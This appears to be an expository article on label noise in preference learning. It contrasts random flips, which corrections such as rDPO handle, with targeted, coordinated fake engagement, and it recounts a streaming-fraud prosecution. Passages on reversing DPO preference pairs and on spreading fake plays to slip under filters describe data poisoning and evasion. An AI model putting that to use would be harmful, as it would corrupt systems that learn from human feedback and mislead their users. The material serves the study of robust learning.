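# Adversarial versus random corruption of logged behavioural labels in preference learning

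## How systems learn preferences from logged behaviour

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. Most recommender systems, many search rankers and some language models learn this way, using logs of clicks, views, purchases, votes and thumbs-up. Engineers call such behaviour implicit feedback when they read it as a sign of preference, as opposed to an explicit rating. It is easy to collect in bulk, and Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, describe it as the main source of supervision for modern recommenders.

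Some entries in a log of user behaviour are wrong. People tap the wrong thumbnail, or buy a present for someone whose tastes differ from their own. Other entries come from people who want the system to learn something false, for example that an unknown video is popular. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) treats natural noise and malicious attacks as separate problems with separate families of defences. Corruption is random when errors occur by chance, independently of each other and of what the system is doing, and adversarial when someone chooses which entries to falsify.

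### From a click to a parameter

When someone opens an app, the recommender picks a few items to show, and each display of an item is called an impression. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes a typical system for an app store with more than a million apps. A retrieval step cuts the catalogue to a short list, and a ranking step sorts the list by score. The system then logs the query, the impressions and what the user did next, and this log becomes the training data.

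*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a click becomes training data in a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built for its recommendation products. The click enters a queue of user actions, while a separate queue carries features that describe the user, the item and the context. A program matches the two by a key unique to the request, sometimes days later, since a customer may not buy an item until days after seeing it. The matched features and label form a training example. A training machine uses the example to adjust the model's parameters slightly, and every few minutes the system copies the changed parameters to the machines that serve users. A click can therefore affect what other users see within minutes. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video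 platform, which takes in tens of billions of log entries a day, too many for anyone to inspect one by one.

A behavioural label is the value that a system assigns to a logged event, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Engineers decide which events get a 1. One of Kuaishou's labels, the "effective view", requires the user to watch past a threshold of, say, five seconds, which varies with the length of the video. At LinkedIn, a post gets a 1 if the member lingered on it, reacted, commented, reposted it or took a similar action (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026, *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*).

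Most negative labels are inferred from a lack of response, because users seldom say that they dislike something. LinkedIn's engineers use posts that a member saw and ignored as negatives, along with other posts from the same training batch, which the member may never have seen. In RecFlow, a dataset of industrial logs, every candidate without an effective view counts as a negative. *DIRECTOR* (2026), which uses the data, notes that this includes items the user was never shown. Negatives can outnumber positives by orders of magnitude, so ByteDance's system trains on only a sample of them so that the few positives still have an effect, and then corrects the predicted odds.

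### False positives and false negatives

The true label $y^*$ is 1 if a user likes an item and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{y}$ is the label in the log. A false positive has $\bar{y}=1$ and $y^*=0$. In click data, this means the user clicked an item they didn't like, and clickbait is one cause. A false negative has $\bar{y}=0$ and $y^*=1$, typically because the user never saw the item or scrolled past it near the bottom of the page.

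Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback*, counted false positives in three public datasets by checking each interaction against reading time or a rating. On the news site Adressa, 247,628 of 419,491 clicks (59%) led to less than ten seconds of reading. Ratings were below three stars for 7% of Amazon book purchases and 16% of Yelp interactions. These shares are hard to compare because they include both free clicks and paid purchases. They also depend heavily on the test used. For example, the ten-second cutoff classes a reader as dissatisfied even if they found the football score they wanted in eight seconds.

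False positives in the log make recommendations less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained the same neural recommender with and without them, and tested both versions only on interactions that satisfied the user. On Adressa, keeping the false positives reduced the share of articles that satisfied the user and appeared in their top 20 recommendations from 0.404 to 0.316. A related measure, which gives more credit for placing good articles near the top, fell by only 4%. On Amazon books, both measures fell by about 9%. A log in which most of the positive labels fail the satisfaction test still produced a usable ranking, though a worse one.

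False negatives cause a different problem, described in *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012). The user-item pairs with no recorded interaction include both items the user does not want and items the user might want later. The system has to rank these same pairs in future. If training labels them all 0, a model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly will predict 0 for all of them and so cannot rank them. Such systems work only because engineers stop them from fitting the data that closely.

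The log alone is not enough to estimate which positives are false and discount them. That would require the probability that an observed positive reflects a real preference, and Zeng and colleagues point out that this probability is not identifiable from ordinary logs, because $y^*$ never appears in them. A site whose readers are satisfied can produce the same clicks as one whose readers are disappointed. Every cleaning method therefore relies on an outside assumption about what errors look like, and an assumption that suits accidental errors may work poorly for deliberate ones.

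### Three learners

The simplest way to learn from labels is to average them for each item. If item $i$ has had $n_i$ impressions and $c_i$ clicks, its click-through rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{c_i}{n_i},$$

and the system ranks items by that number. One more impression with label $y$ changes the average by $(y-\hat{p}_i)/(n_i+1)$. The surprise in the label sets the size of the move and the amount of earlier data damps it. The average is the same for every user, and a label on one item has no effect on the estimate for any other.

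Personalised recommenders need something richer. The common design gives each user $u$ a vector $\mathbf{w}_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$, both of perhaps a few dozen numbers, and scores the pair by their dot product:

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \langle \mathbf{w}_u, \mathbf{h}_i\rangle = \sum_{f} w_{uf}\,h_{if}.$$

One can think of each position $f$ as a trait, such as how much a film leans towards comedy and how much a viewer likes comedy, although nobody assigns the traits by hand. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) gives this form for simple matrix factorisation and for "two-tower" networks, which compute the vectors from descriptions of the user and the item. X's published code for its For You feed (X, 2026) uses the same form to find posts from accounts that a user does not follow. A larger model then predicts the probabilities of a click, a like, a reply,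 a mute and other actions, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of those probabilities.

Training finds the vectors. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. Its gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little, so training repeatedly steps the parameters in the opposite direction. For clicks, a usual choice is to turn the score into a probability $p=\sigma(\hat{y}_{ui})$ with the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and to take the cross-entropy loss $-[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)]$. Leaving aside the terms that keep the vectors small, one step with learning rate $\alpha$ then changes the item's vector to

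$$\mathbf{h}_i + \alpha\,(y-p)\,\mathbf{w}_u,$$

and changes the user's vector in the same way with the roles swapped. Suppose the model gave the click a probability of 5%. If the click happens, the factor $y-p$ is 0.95; if it does not, the factor is $-0.05$. The unexpected click moves the item's vector 19 times as far. It also moves it towards the vector of the person who clicked, which raises the item's score for everyone with similar tastes. A false label in this kind of model leaks into predictions for people who had nothing to do with it.

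A ranking needs only the order of the items, which is the reason for learning from pairs. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

An option has a 50% chance of winning against one with an equal score, 73% if it leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores unique by requiring them to sum to zero. With two options, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of wins over losses, so 75 wins and 25 losses give $\ln 3$, about 1.1.

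Rendle and colleagues applied this formula to clicks by assuming that a user prefers each item they clicked to every item they did not. They replaced $\theta_i-\theta_j$ with the difference of two dot products. An account with one recorded click in a catalogue of 100,000 items therefore supplies 99,999 preferences, and the training procedure samples from these at random.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of work showing that maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including a single scale of quality and independence across pairs, and adds that real data often violate them. Rendle and colleagues also assume that users act independently of one another, which is roughly true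 of ordinary people but not of two hundred accounts run by one operator.

Language models learn from pairs too. In the older procedure, people compare two answers to the same prompt, engineers fit a Bradley–Terry "reward model" to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ directly on prompts $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It scores any answer $y$ by how much likelier that answer has become than it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training:

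$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the new model to the old one. Training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the logged pairs. This is Bradley–Terry again, with the language model supplying the scores. A training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. That helps when the labels are right. If the model already scores the better answer 3 points higher and someone reverses the label, though, the reversed pair gets a weight of 0.95, where the honest label would have had 0.05.

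### A thousand false clicks

A shop might rank 100,000 items by click-through rate after showing each one 1,000 times, with genuine clicks giving rates from about 1% to 15%. If the log then gains 1,000 false clicks, each with its own impression, it holds 100,001,000 labels, and about one in 100,000 is false.

If the false clicks are scattered at random, nearly all of them land on different items. An item with 50 genuine clicks in 1,000 impressions that receives one false click goes from a click rate of 5.0% to 51/1,001, or 5.09%. Chance alone shifts a rate measured on 1,000 impressions by about 0.7 percentage points, far more than the false click does, so the ranking hardly changes.

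If all 1,000 false clicks go to that one item, it has 1,050 clicks from 2,000 impressions, a rate of 52.5%. It moves from the middle of the catalogue to first place, far above the best honest item. In a recommender that uses vectors, the false clicks would instead move the item's vector 1,000 steps towards the accounts that made them. The overall error rate is the same whether the false clicks are concentrated or scattered, so the shop cannot use it to judge how wrong its ranking is. The shop would need to know which items the errors affected and whether someone chose those items.

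## Why random label noise averages out and how it is corrected

Random flips distort every item's average label by the same rule, so a learner with enough data can correct for them. The standard model, random classification noise, comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). Each label starts out correct and is then flipped with probability $\eta$, the flip rate, independently of the example and of the other flips.

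Let $p$ be the true share of positive labels for an item. A recorded 1 is either a true 1 that survived, with probability $(1-\eta)p$, or a true 0 that the coin reversed, with probability $\eta(1-p)$. The observed rate is the sum:

$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)p+\eta(1-p) = (1-2\eta)p+\eta.$$

With $\eta=0.3$, true rates of 0.6 and 0.4 appear as 0.54 and 0.46. Every rate moves towards 0.5, but the order stays the same. At $\eta=0.5$ every item shows a rate of 0.5 and the labels carry no information, and at higher values of $\eta$ the order reverses.

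A smaller gap takes more labels to detect. The chance error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at a flip rate of 30%, which makes the gap 0.4 times as wide, detecting it takes $1/0.4^2=6.25$ times as many labels. For a flip rate $\eta$ the factor is $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. To put three standard errors between the items with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a shop needs about 108 clean labels for each item, or about 700 labels with 30% flipped. The ratio is slightly above 6.25 because flips also move the rates nearer one half, where they fluctuate more. This extra fluctuation matters much more for rare events. True rates of 5% and 4% become 32% and 31.6%, and separating them takes about 32 times as many labels as it would without flips.

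A symmetric flip rate of 30% is unrealistic for click logs. Since $\tilde p$ can't fall below $\eta$, a single item with a well-measured click rate of 1% shows that symmetric flips affect at most 1% of the log. The 30% rate is more plausible for pairwise judgements, where people compare two similar answers and often pick the wrong one. Click errors are lopsided and need a model with two flip rates, described below.

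### Choosing a model with noisy labels

A learner usually has to choose among many candidate rules. Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight, from travellers whose luggage has been searched. If the searches never miss contraband, the official can adopt any rule that fits every traveller so far. But a single missed stash means a smuggler is labelled innocent, and then there may be no rule that fits every traveller. Angluin and Laird proposed picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, and proved that this works.

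Consider a rule that is wrong on a fraction $d$ of examples. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is

$$(1-\eta)d+\eta(1-d) = \eta+(1-2\eta)d.$$

A perfect rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. A rule whose error is at least $\tau$, the most the learner will tolerate, disagrees with at least $\eta+(1-2\eta)\tau$. If the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half of that gap, no bad rule can come out on top. For $N$ candidate rules and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that this many examples are enough:

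$$m \ge \frac{2}{\tau^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With a million rules, a tolerated error of 5%, a failure probability of 1% and a flip rate of 30%, that is about 95,600 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 3,500. The size of an infinite class of rules is measured by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For such classes, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sample size of order $D/\bigl(\tau(1-2\eta)^2\bigr)$, up to logarithmic factors. This sample size depends less steeply on $\tau$ but grows with the flip rate in the same way.

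Diochnos points out that the disagreement formula holds even when no candidate is perfect, which matters for recommenders because none of them is. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, models with true error rates of 10% and 20% will disagree with 34% and 38% of the labels, respectively. An engineer who compares them on a large noisy test set will pick the better model but badly underestimate its accuracy.

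The learner needs an upper bound on $\eta$ that is below one half. The required sample grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches one half, so without such a bound the learner can never be confident that it has enough data. Angluin and Laird first assume a bound and then show how to estimate one. A perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate $\eta$, so the lowest disagreement rate among candidate rules in a large sample should be close to $\eta$.

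The procedure tries upper bounds of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on for the flip rate $\eta$, halving the distance to one half each time and drawing a fresh, larger sample. It accepts a bound once some rule's rate of disagreement with the labels falls below it by a safety margin of half the bound's distance to one half. If $\eta$ is 0.3, the first bound, 0.25, fails. The next, 0.375, has a margin of 0.0625, so the best rule must disagree with fewer than 31.25% of labels, which it usually will. The learner then assumes a flip rate of 0.375 and collects 16 times the sample it would need without label noise, although 6.25 times would have been enough.

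The lowest disagreement rate estimates $\eta$ only if the class contains a perfect rule. In preference data, that rate also includes the model's mistakes and real differences in taste, so it is still an upper bound on $\eta$, but perhaps a very loose one. An observed preference rate of 0.54 might mean a true rate of 0.6 with 30% of labels flipped, or a true rate of 0.54 with none flipped, and the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

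### Correcting the loss

Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable. Practical systems instead minimise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, $\ell(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the model's score in favour of the recorded label. Random flips bias this loss because confident mistakes increase it heavily. If everyone prefers one answer but 30% of the labels are reversed, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of only 70%, which is a score difference of 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

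Random flips are harmless for a single pair, since the right answer still wins, but less harmless for a whole set of scores. Suppose A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. At a flip rate of 30%, the observed win rates correspond to leads of 0.63, 0.63 and 0.81. The first two leads sum to 1.26 rather than 0.81, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three exactly.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a replacement loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss. The true label may favour either side, which gives two conditions:

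$$(1-\eta)\tilde\ell(z)+\eta\,\tilde\ell(-z)=\ell(z),\qquad (1-\eta)\tilde\ell(-z)+\eta\,\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(-z).$$

To solve them, multiply the first by $1-\eta$, subtract $\eta$ times the second, and divide by $1-2\eta$:

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(z)-\eta\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\eta}.$$

For example, if the model scores the correct option 1.5 above the other, the clean loss is 0.20. With $\eta=0.3$, the corrected loss is $-0.92$ when the label is correct and 2.83 when it has been flipped. The expected corrected loss is $0.7\times(-0.92)+0.3\times2.83$, which equals the clean loss of 0.20, up to rounding. The correction removes the bias but makes the loss on individual labels vary more, so extra data is still needed.

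For cross-entropy the formula simplifies, because $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$:

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(z)-\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\,z.$$

Subtracting a straight line leaves the curve convex, so training a linear model still can't get stuck in a false minimum. Natarajan and colleagues show that some other losses, including the hinge loss of support vector machines, don't stay convex after correction. Subtracting the line also makes the loss on any single label fall without limit as the model grows more confident in that label. Only the balance between correct and reversed labels on similar examples prevents this, which seems a real weakness for a large model that sees each example once. The theorems avoid the problem by limiting the size of the parameters or of the loss.

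In their experiments on a two-dimensional benchmark, an ordinary support vector machine with no correction scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% after 40% of the training labels were flipped at random. But on a heart-disease dataset with only 270 examples, the corrected loss scored 83% at a flip rate of 20% and 57% at 40%, where always guessing the larger class would score 56%. By the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule, 270 labels at a flip rate of 40% are equivalent to about 11 clean ones, and changing the loss cannot make up for that.

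### Noisy preference pairs

The same correction fits DPO almost unchanged. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference pair has its two answers swapped with probability $\eta$. Writing $z=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ for the model's lead for the recorded winner, their loss, rDPO, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{-(1-\eta)\ln\sigma(z)+\eta\ln\sigma(-z)}{1-2\eta}\right].$$

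In a training step, rDPO gives each pair the ordinary DPO weight plus a constant, $\eta/(1-2\eta)$. The constant also makes the steps on reversed pairs larger, but honest labels outnumber reversed ones, so on average it pushes the scores in the correct direction. In the earlier example of a model with a correct lead of 3 points, DPO's weights are 0.05 for an honest label and 0.95 for a reversed one. With 30% flips, the average DPO step is $0.7\times0.05-0.3\times0.95$, or about $-0.25$, which shrinks the lead. rDPO raises the weights to 0.80 and 1.70, and the average step becomes 0.05, the same as with clean labels.

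An older heuristic, conservative DPO, subtracts $\eta$ from the weight instead. This makes the model more cautious but does not remove the bias. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the better of two continuations, then reversed 40% of the 10,000 training pairs at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward, out of a possible 1, was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO trained on clean pairs.

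In theory, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as much data as DPO on clean pairs, so these 10,000 pairs were worth roughly 400 clean ones. That was evidently enough for a task as simple as writing positively about a film. The correction did less well in the older procedure with a separate reward model, where it raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The experimenters also flipped the labels at random, which matched the theory's assumption exactly.

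In practice the flip rate $\eta$ is unknown, so both groups choose the value that performs best on held-out data. Natarajan and colleagues also tested their methods with flip rates that were wrong by 0.1 to 0.4 and found that accuracy usually changed little, though it declined as the error in the flip rate grew.

### Flip rates that vary

The first assumption to relax is that both labels flip equally often. Let a true 1 become a 0 with probability $\eta_1$, and a true 0 become a 1 with probability $\eta_0$. The observed rate is then

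$$\tilde p=(1-\eta_1-\eta_0)\,p+\eta_0,$$

which still preserves the order of the items as long as $\eta_1+\eta_0<1$. One of the two rates can even exceed one half. Suppose users overlook 60% of the items they would like and accidentally click 2% of those they wouldn't. An item that everybody likes then gets a click rate of 40%. The ranking is intact, but a system that recommends only items with a better than even chance of a click will recommend nothing.

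Natarajan and colleagues show that reweighting the labels corrects the cutoff. Errors on recorded clicks get a weight of $(1+\eta_1-\eta_0)/2$ and errors on recorded non-clicks get $(1-\eta_1+\eta_0)/2$. Here the weights are 0.79 and 0.21, so an error on a recorded click counts almost four times as much as one on a recorded non-click, which makes sense when most missing clicks are oversights.

However, users overlook items at the bottom of a page more often than items at the top, so a single $\eta_1$ for the whole log is also too simple. The Massart noise model allows each example $x$ to have its own flip rate $\eta(x)$, as long as every rate stays below some bound that is less than one half. The correct label is still more likely than the wrong one for every example, so a rule that always predicts correctly still has the fewest expected disagreements with the logged labels.

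The noise can now change the order of imperfect candidates, though. An item with a true rate of 0.60 and 40% flips shows 0.52, and falls behind an item with a true rate of 0.55 and no flips. The same can happen to models. Each mistake on an example adds $1-2\eta(x)$ to a rule's expected disagreements with the noisy labels, so mistakes on very noisy examples add little. A rule that errs on 20% of examples, all with a flip rate of 40%, therefore scores better than one that errs on 10% with clean labels (0.04 extra disagreements against 0.10). More data won't reverse that preference. Diochnos describes an algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues as a major breakthrough for linear rules under Massart noise, but the algorithm's guarantee bounds error on the noisy labels, which is weaker than guaranteeing agreement with the true ones.

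Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, go further and let the flip rate $\eta_x$ of a preference pair exceed one half. If $p_\theta$ is the model's probability that the recorded winner really is better, they minimise

$$-\ln\bigl[(1-\eta_x)\,p_\theta+\eta_x(1-p_\theta)\bigr].$$

One correction includes the flip rate $\eta_x$ in the model's prediction, so that the model learns to predict the recorded label, whether or not it was flipped. A pair with $\eta_x=0.5$ has no effect on training, and a pair with a higher flip rate pushes the model towards the answer recorded as the loser. A small second model estimates $\eta_x$ from the length of the answers, the probability the language model assigns them, and the gap between their scores.

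To test this, Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They reversed the pairs most likely to flip under a simulated flipping rule based on such features. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that each model ordered correctly.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
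| rDPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

At 40%, rDPO did worse than chance, though the total share of reversed pairs was the same as in the film-review experiment. A correction that assumes a single flip rate evidently fails when the flips cluster on one type of input. The table is weaker evidence for the new method, because its flip model had much the same form as the rule that generated the flips. With no added flips, the new method was about 5 points more accurate than DPO, but its generated answers were no better, as judged by another language model.

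The method's theory is also somewhat circular, because the proof that it recovers the true preferences assumes an accurate flip model, and the proof that the flip model converges assumes accurate preferences. Xu and colleagues handle this by training the flip model first, during a warm-up phase. On a second dataset with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up cut accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% at one setting. The method relies on the outside assumption that flips depend on a few visible features.

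### Independence and location

The guarantees for random noise depend on two assumptions. One is that errors occur independently. If a logging bug reverses labels in blocks of 100, a log of 10,000 labels contains only 100 independent draws, and the chance error in the share of flipped labels is ten times as large as with independent flips. An annotator who misreads the instructions has a similar effect. The sample-size formulas treat each label as independent, so in such cases they will far underestimate how many labels are needed.

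The other assumption is that nobody chooses where the errors fall. Diochnos uses this to separate noise from poisoning, and presents a result by Robert Sloan that shows why it matters. Suppose a coin toss selects the examples, as before, but an adversary then decides whether to reverse each selected label and can change nothing else. If a perfect rule exists, the learner needs no more data than under purely random flips. Each selected label that the adversary leaves alone gives the perfect rule one fewer disagreement with the data, and any other rule at most one fewer, so this never reduces the perfect rule's advantage.

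Natarajan and colleagues' theorems assume that labels flip independently. Their paper opens by describing noisy labels as the work of an adversary, but it leaves flips chosen by an adversary to future work. Correcting for the overall flip rate does not undo flips aimed at a single item, like the shop's thousand false clicks. Suppose a log holds 10,000 labels, 100 of them for one item, and an adversary reverses 30 of those 100, raising the item's share of positive labels from 40% to 70%. The overall flip rate is 0.3%, and correcting for it moves the item's estimate from 70.0% to 70.1%, slightly further from the true 40%.

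## How fabricated engagement differs from honest error

Fabricated engagement is targeted, correlated and adaptive, unlike honest error. An adversary who reverses 30 labels on one item does more damage than 30 accidents because the adversary chooses the item. The false labels also push in the same direction, and whoever produces them can change tactics when the platform does. Each of these properties harms the learner differently.

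### Errors that fall where they matter

False labels matter most near a decision threshold. Suppose a site recommends the ten items with the highest click rates. After 10,000 impressions each, the tenth item has 500 clicks and the eleventh has 480. Twenty-two false clicks on the eleventh item, each with its own impression, would put it in the top ten. The same 22 clicks on the leading item would not change which items the site recommends.

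In a recommender that uses vectors, the injector also chooses who appears to click. Since a click from account $v$ moves the item's vector towards $\mathbf{w}_v$, it changes the item's score for any other user $u$ by

$$\alpha(1-p)\,\langle \mathbf{w}_u,\mathbf{w}_v\rangle.$$

The score falls for users whose tastes are opposed to those of $v$. An accidental click comes from whichever user made the mistake, but an injector can give a fake account a history that resembles the audience the injector wants to reach. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005) give the example of a children's fantasy author, who would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

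Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* that an injector can demote an item by promoting others above it. Every label on the demoted item is then honest, so an engineer who inspects those labels will find nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is also a poor indicator of an attack. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) cite experiments in which effective attacks left it largely intact.

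Some people who inject fake engagement want to degrade a platform's recommendations as a whole, for instance to hurt a rival. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls such attacks untargeted, but the attacker still looks for the users and items whose labels do the most damage.

### Errors that add up

Suppose $n$ false clicks fall on two items, A and B, that compete for one place. If each click on A counts as $+1$ and each click on B as $-1$, the sum is A's false lead over B. If a fair coin decides where each click lands, the sum averages zero. Each click adds 1 to the variance, so the sum has variance $n$ and a typical size of $\sqrt n$. If one operator sends every click to A, the sum is $n$. With 10,000 false clicks, the lead is about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

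A little coordination is enough to matter. If every two clicks have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$n+n(n-1)\rho.$$

When the correlation between false clicks is $\rho=0.01$, any two agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, which nobody would notice by looking at pairs. But with 10,000 false clicks, the typical lead of one option over the other rises from 100 to about 1,000.

More data reduces only the shift caused by independent errors. If 1% of $N$ labels are false, independent errors shift the average by about $\sqrt{0.01/N}$, which is 0.1 percentage points for 10,000 labels and 0.01 for a million. Coordinated errors shift it by a full percentage point at either size, as long as the injector adds enough false labels to make up 1% of the log.

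Fake users shift an item's vector further when their own vectors point the same way, because vectors pointing in random directions partly cancel. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified recommender in which an item's vector starts as the average of its users' vectors, each multiplied by $+1$ for a good rating or $-1$ for a bad one. If 100 fake users with vectors of length 1 join 10,000 genuine users, and the fake vectors point in random directions, their sum has a length of about 10 and moves the average by about 0.001. If the fake vectors all point the same way, their sum has a length of 100 and moves the average about ten times as far.

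### Honest errors that lean one way

Honest errors can also be correlated. People notice the top of a page more than the bottom, whatever is there, and a misleading headline fools many readers in the same way. This systematic noise grows in proportion to $n$, as coordinated fakes do, so a larger log doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of robust recommenders leaves out work devoted to bias, so the usual division into natural noise and malicious attacks tends to miss correlated honest errors, which fall between the two.

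Suppose 90% of visitors notice the first slot and 30% notice the fifth. Of those who notice each item, 10% would click item A and 20% would click item B. With A in the first slot and B in the fifth, the click rates are 9% and 6%, so the worse item ranks higher no matter how long the site collects data. But the site can swap the two items for a small random share of visitors, among whom A gets 3% and B gets 18%. Each item's click rate is three times as high in the first slot as in the fifth, and the site can divide out that factor.

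Correcting for position bias works because visitors aren't trying to defeat the correction. The bias favours whichever item occupies the slot, and it stays the same while engineers measure it. Clickbait is closer to fabrication, since a publisher picks the headline and may well test several against the ranking system. But the clicks are honest, and readers who leave after a few seconds give the system evidence that they were disappointed. Fake accounts can be made to stay on the page, so they need not produce that evidence.

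| Corruption | Example | Targeted | Correlated | Adaptive | Combined push of $n$ errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Slips of the thumb | No | No | No | About $\sqrt n$ |
| Systematic | Clicks due to a high position | No | Yes | No | Proportional to $n$ |
| Fabricated | Clicks from one operator's accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to $n$ |

### Errors that respond to the filter

Burke and colleagues note that recommenders are designed to let strangers change the system's behaviour. In most other computer systems, a stranger could do this only by breaking in. A recommender's filter therefore has to classify behaviour by whether it looks honest, and an injector can learn what the filter accepts.

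If a platform removes any song with more than $T$ suspicious plays, an injector with $S$ fake plays can avoid removal by spreading them over at least $S/T$ songs. Halving $T$ doubles the minimum number of songs but doesn't stop the fraud. Such adaptation also makes past measurements unreliable, because a filter that caught 95% of last year's fakes may catch far fewer of those designed after it was introduced. Zhang, Cao and colleagues add that filters built on assumed attack patterns can misjudge genuine users when the pattern changes.

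Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. In the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he used automated accounts to play songs he owned and collected the royalties. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, could produce 661,440 streams daily. At half a cent per stream, he expected about 1.2 million dollars a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

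His own catalogue was too small to hide the fake streams. In March 2018 a distributor warned him that one song showed the usual signs of abuse, and in October it reported complaints from several stores. That month he began streaming AI-generated songs, and he eventually acquired hundreds of thousands of them. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in May 2019. A month later he had reached 88 million streams and asked for another 10,000 songs to spread them over. By February 2024 he was boasting of more than 4 billion streams and 12 million dollars in royalties since 2019. If his catalogue held 200,000 songs, 4 billion streams in five years would be about 11 a day per song.

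Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October. Prosecutors had wanted a term closer to four years, Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Smith also agreed to return about 8 million dollars, less than the 10 million or more alleged in the indictment.

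The case is good evidence of the scale and adaptation of fabricated engagement, but weaker evidence about manipulating recommendations. Platforms divide a royalty pool according to each rights holder's share of all streams, so a thousand plays earn roughly the same on one song as they do spread across a hundred. Smith could therefore spread his streams for little more than the price of extra songs. Someone who wants a single song at the top of a ranking has to concentrate the plays on it and hide them another way, usually by making the accounts look like ordinary listeners.

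### From random filler to optimized profiles

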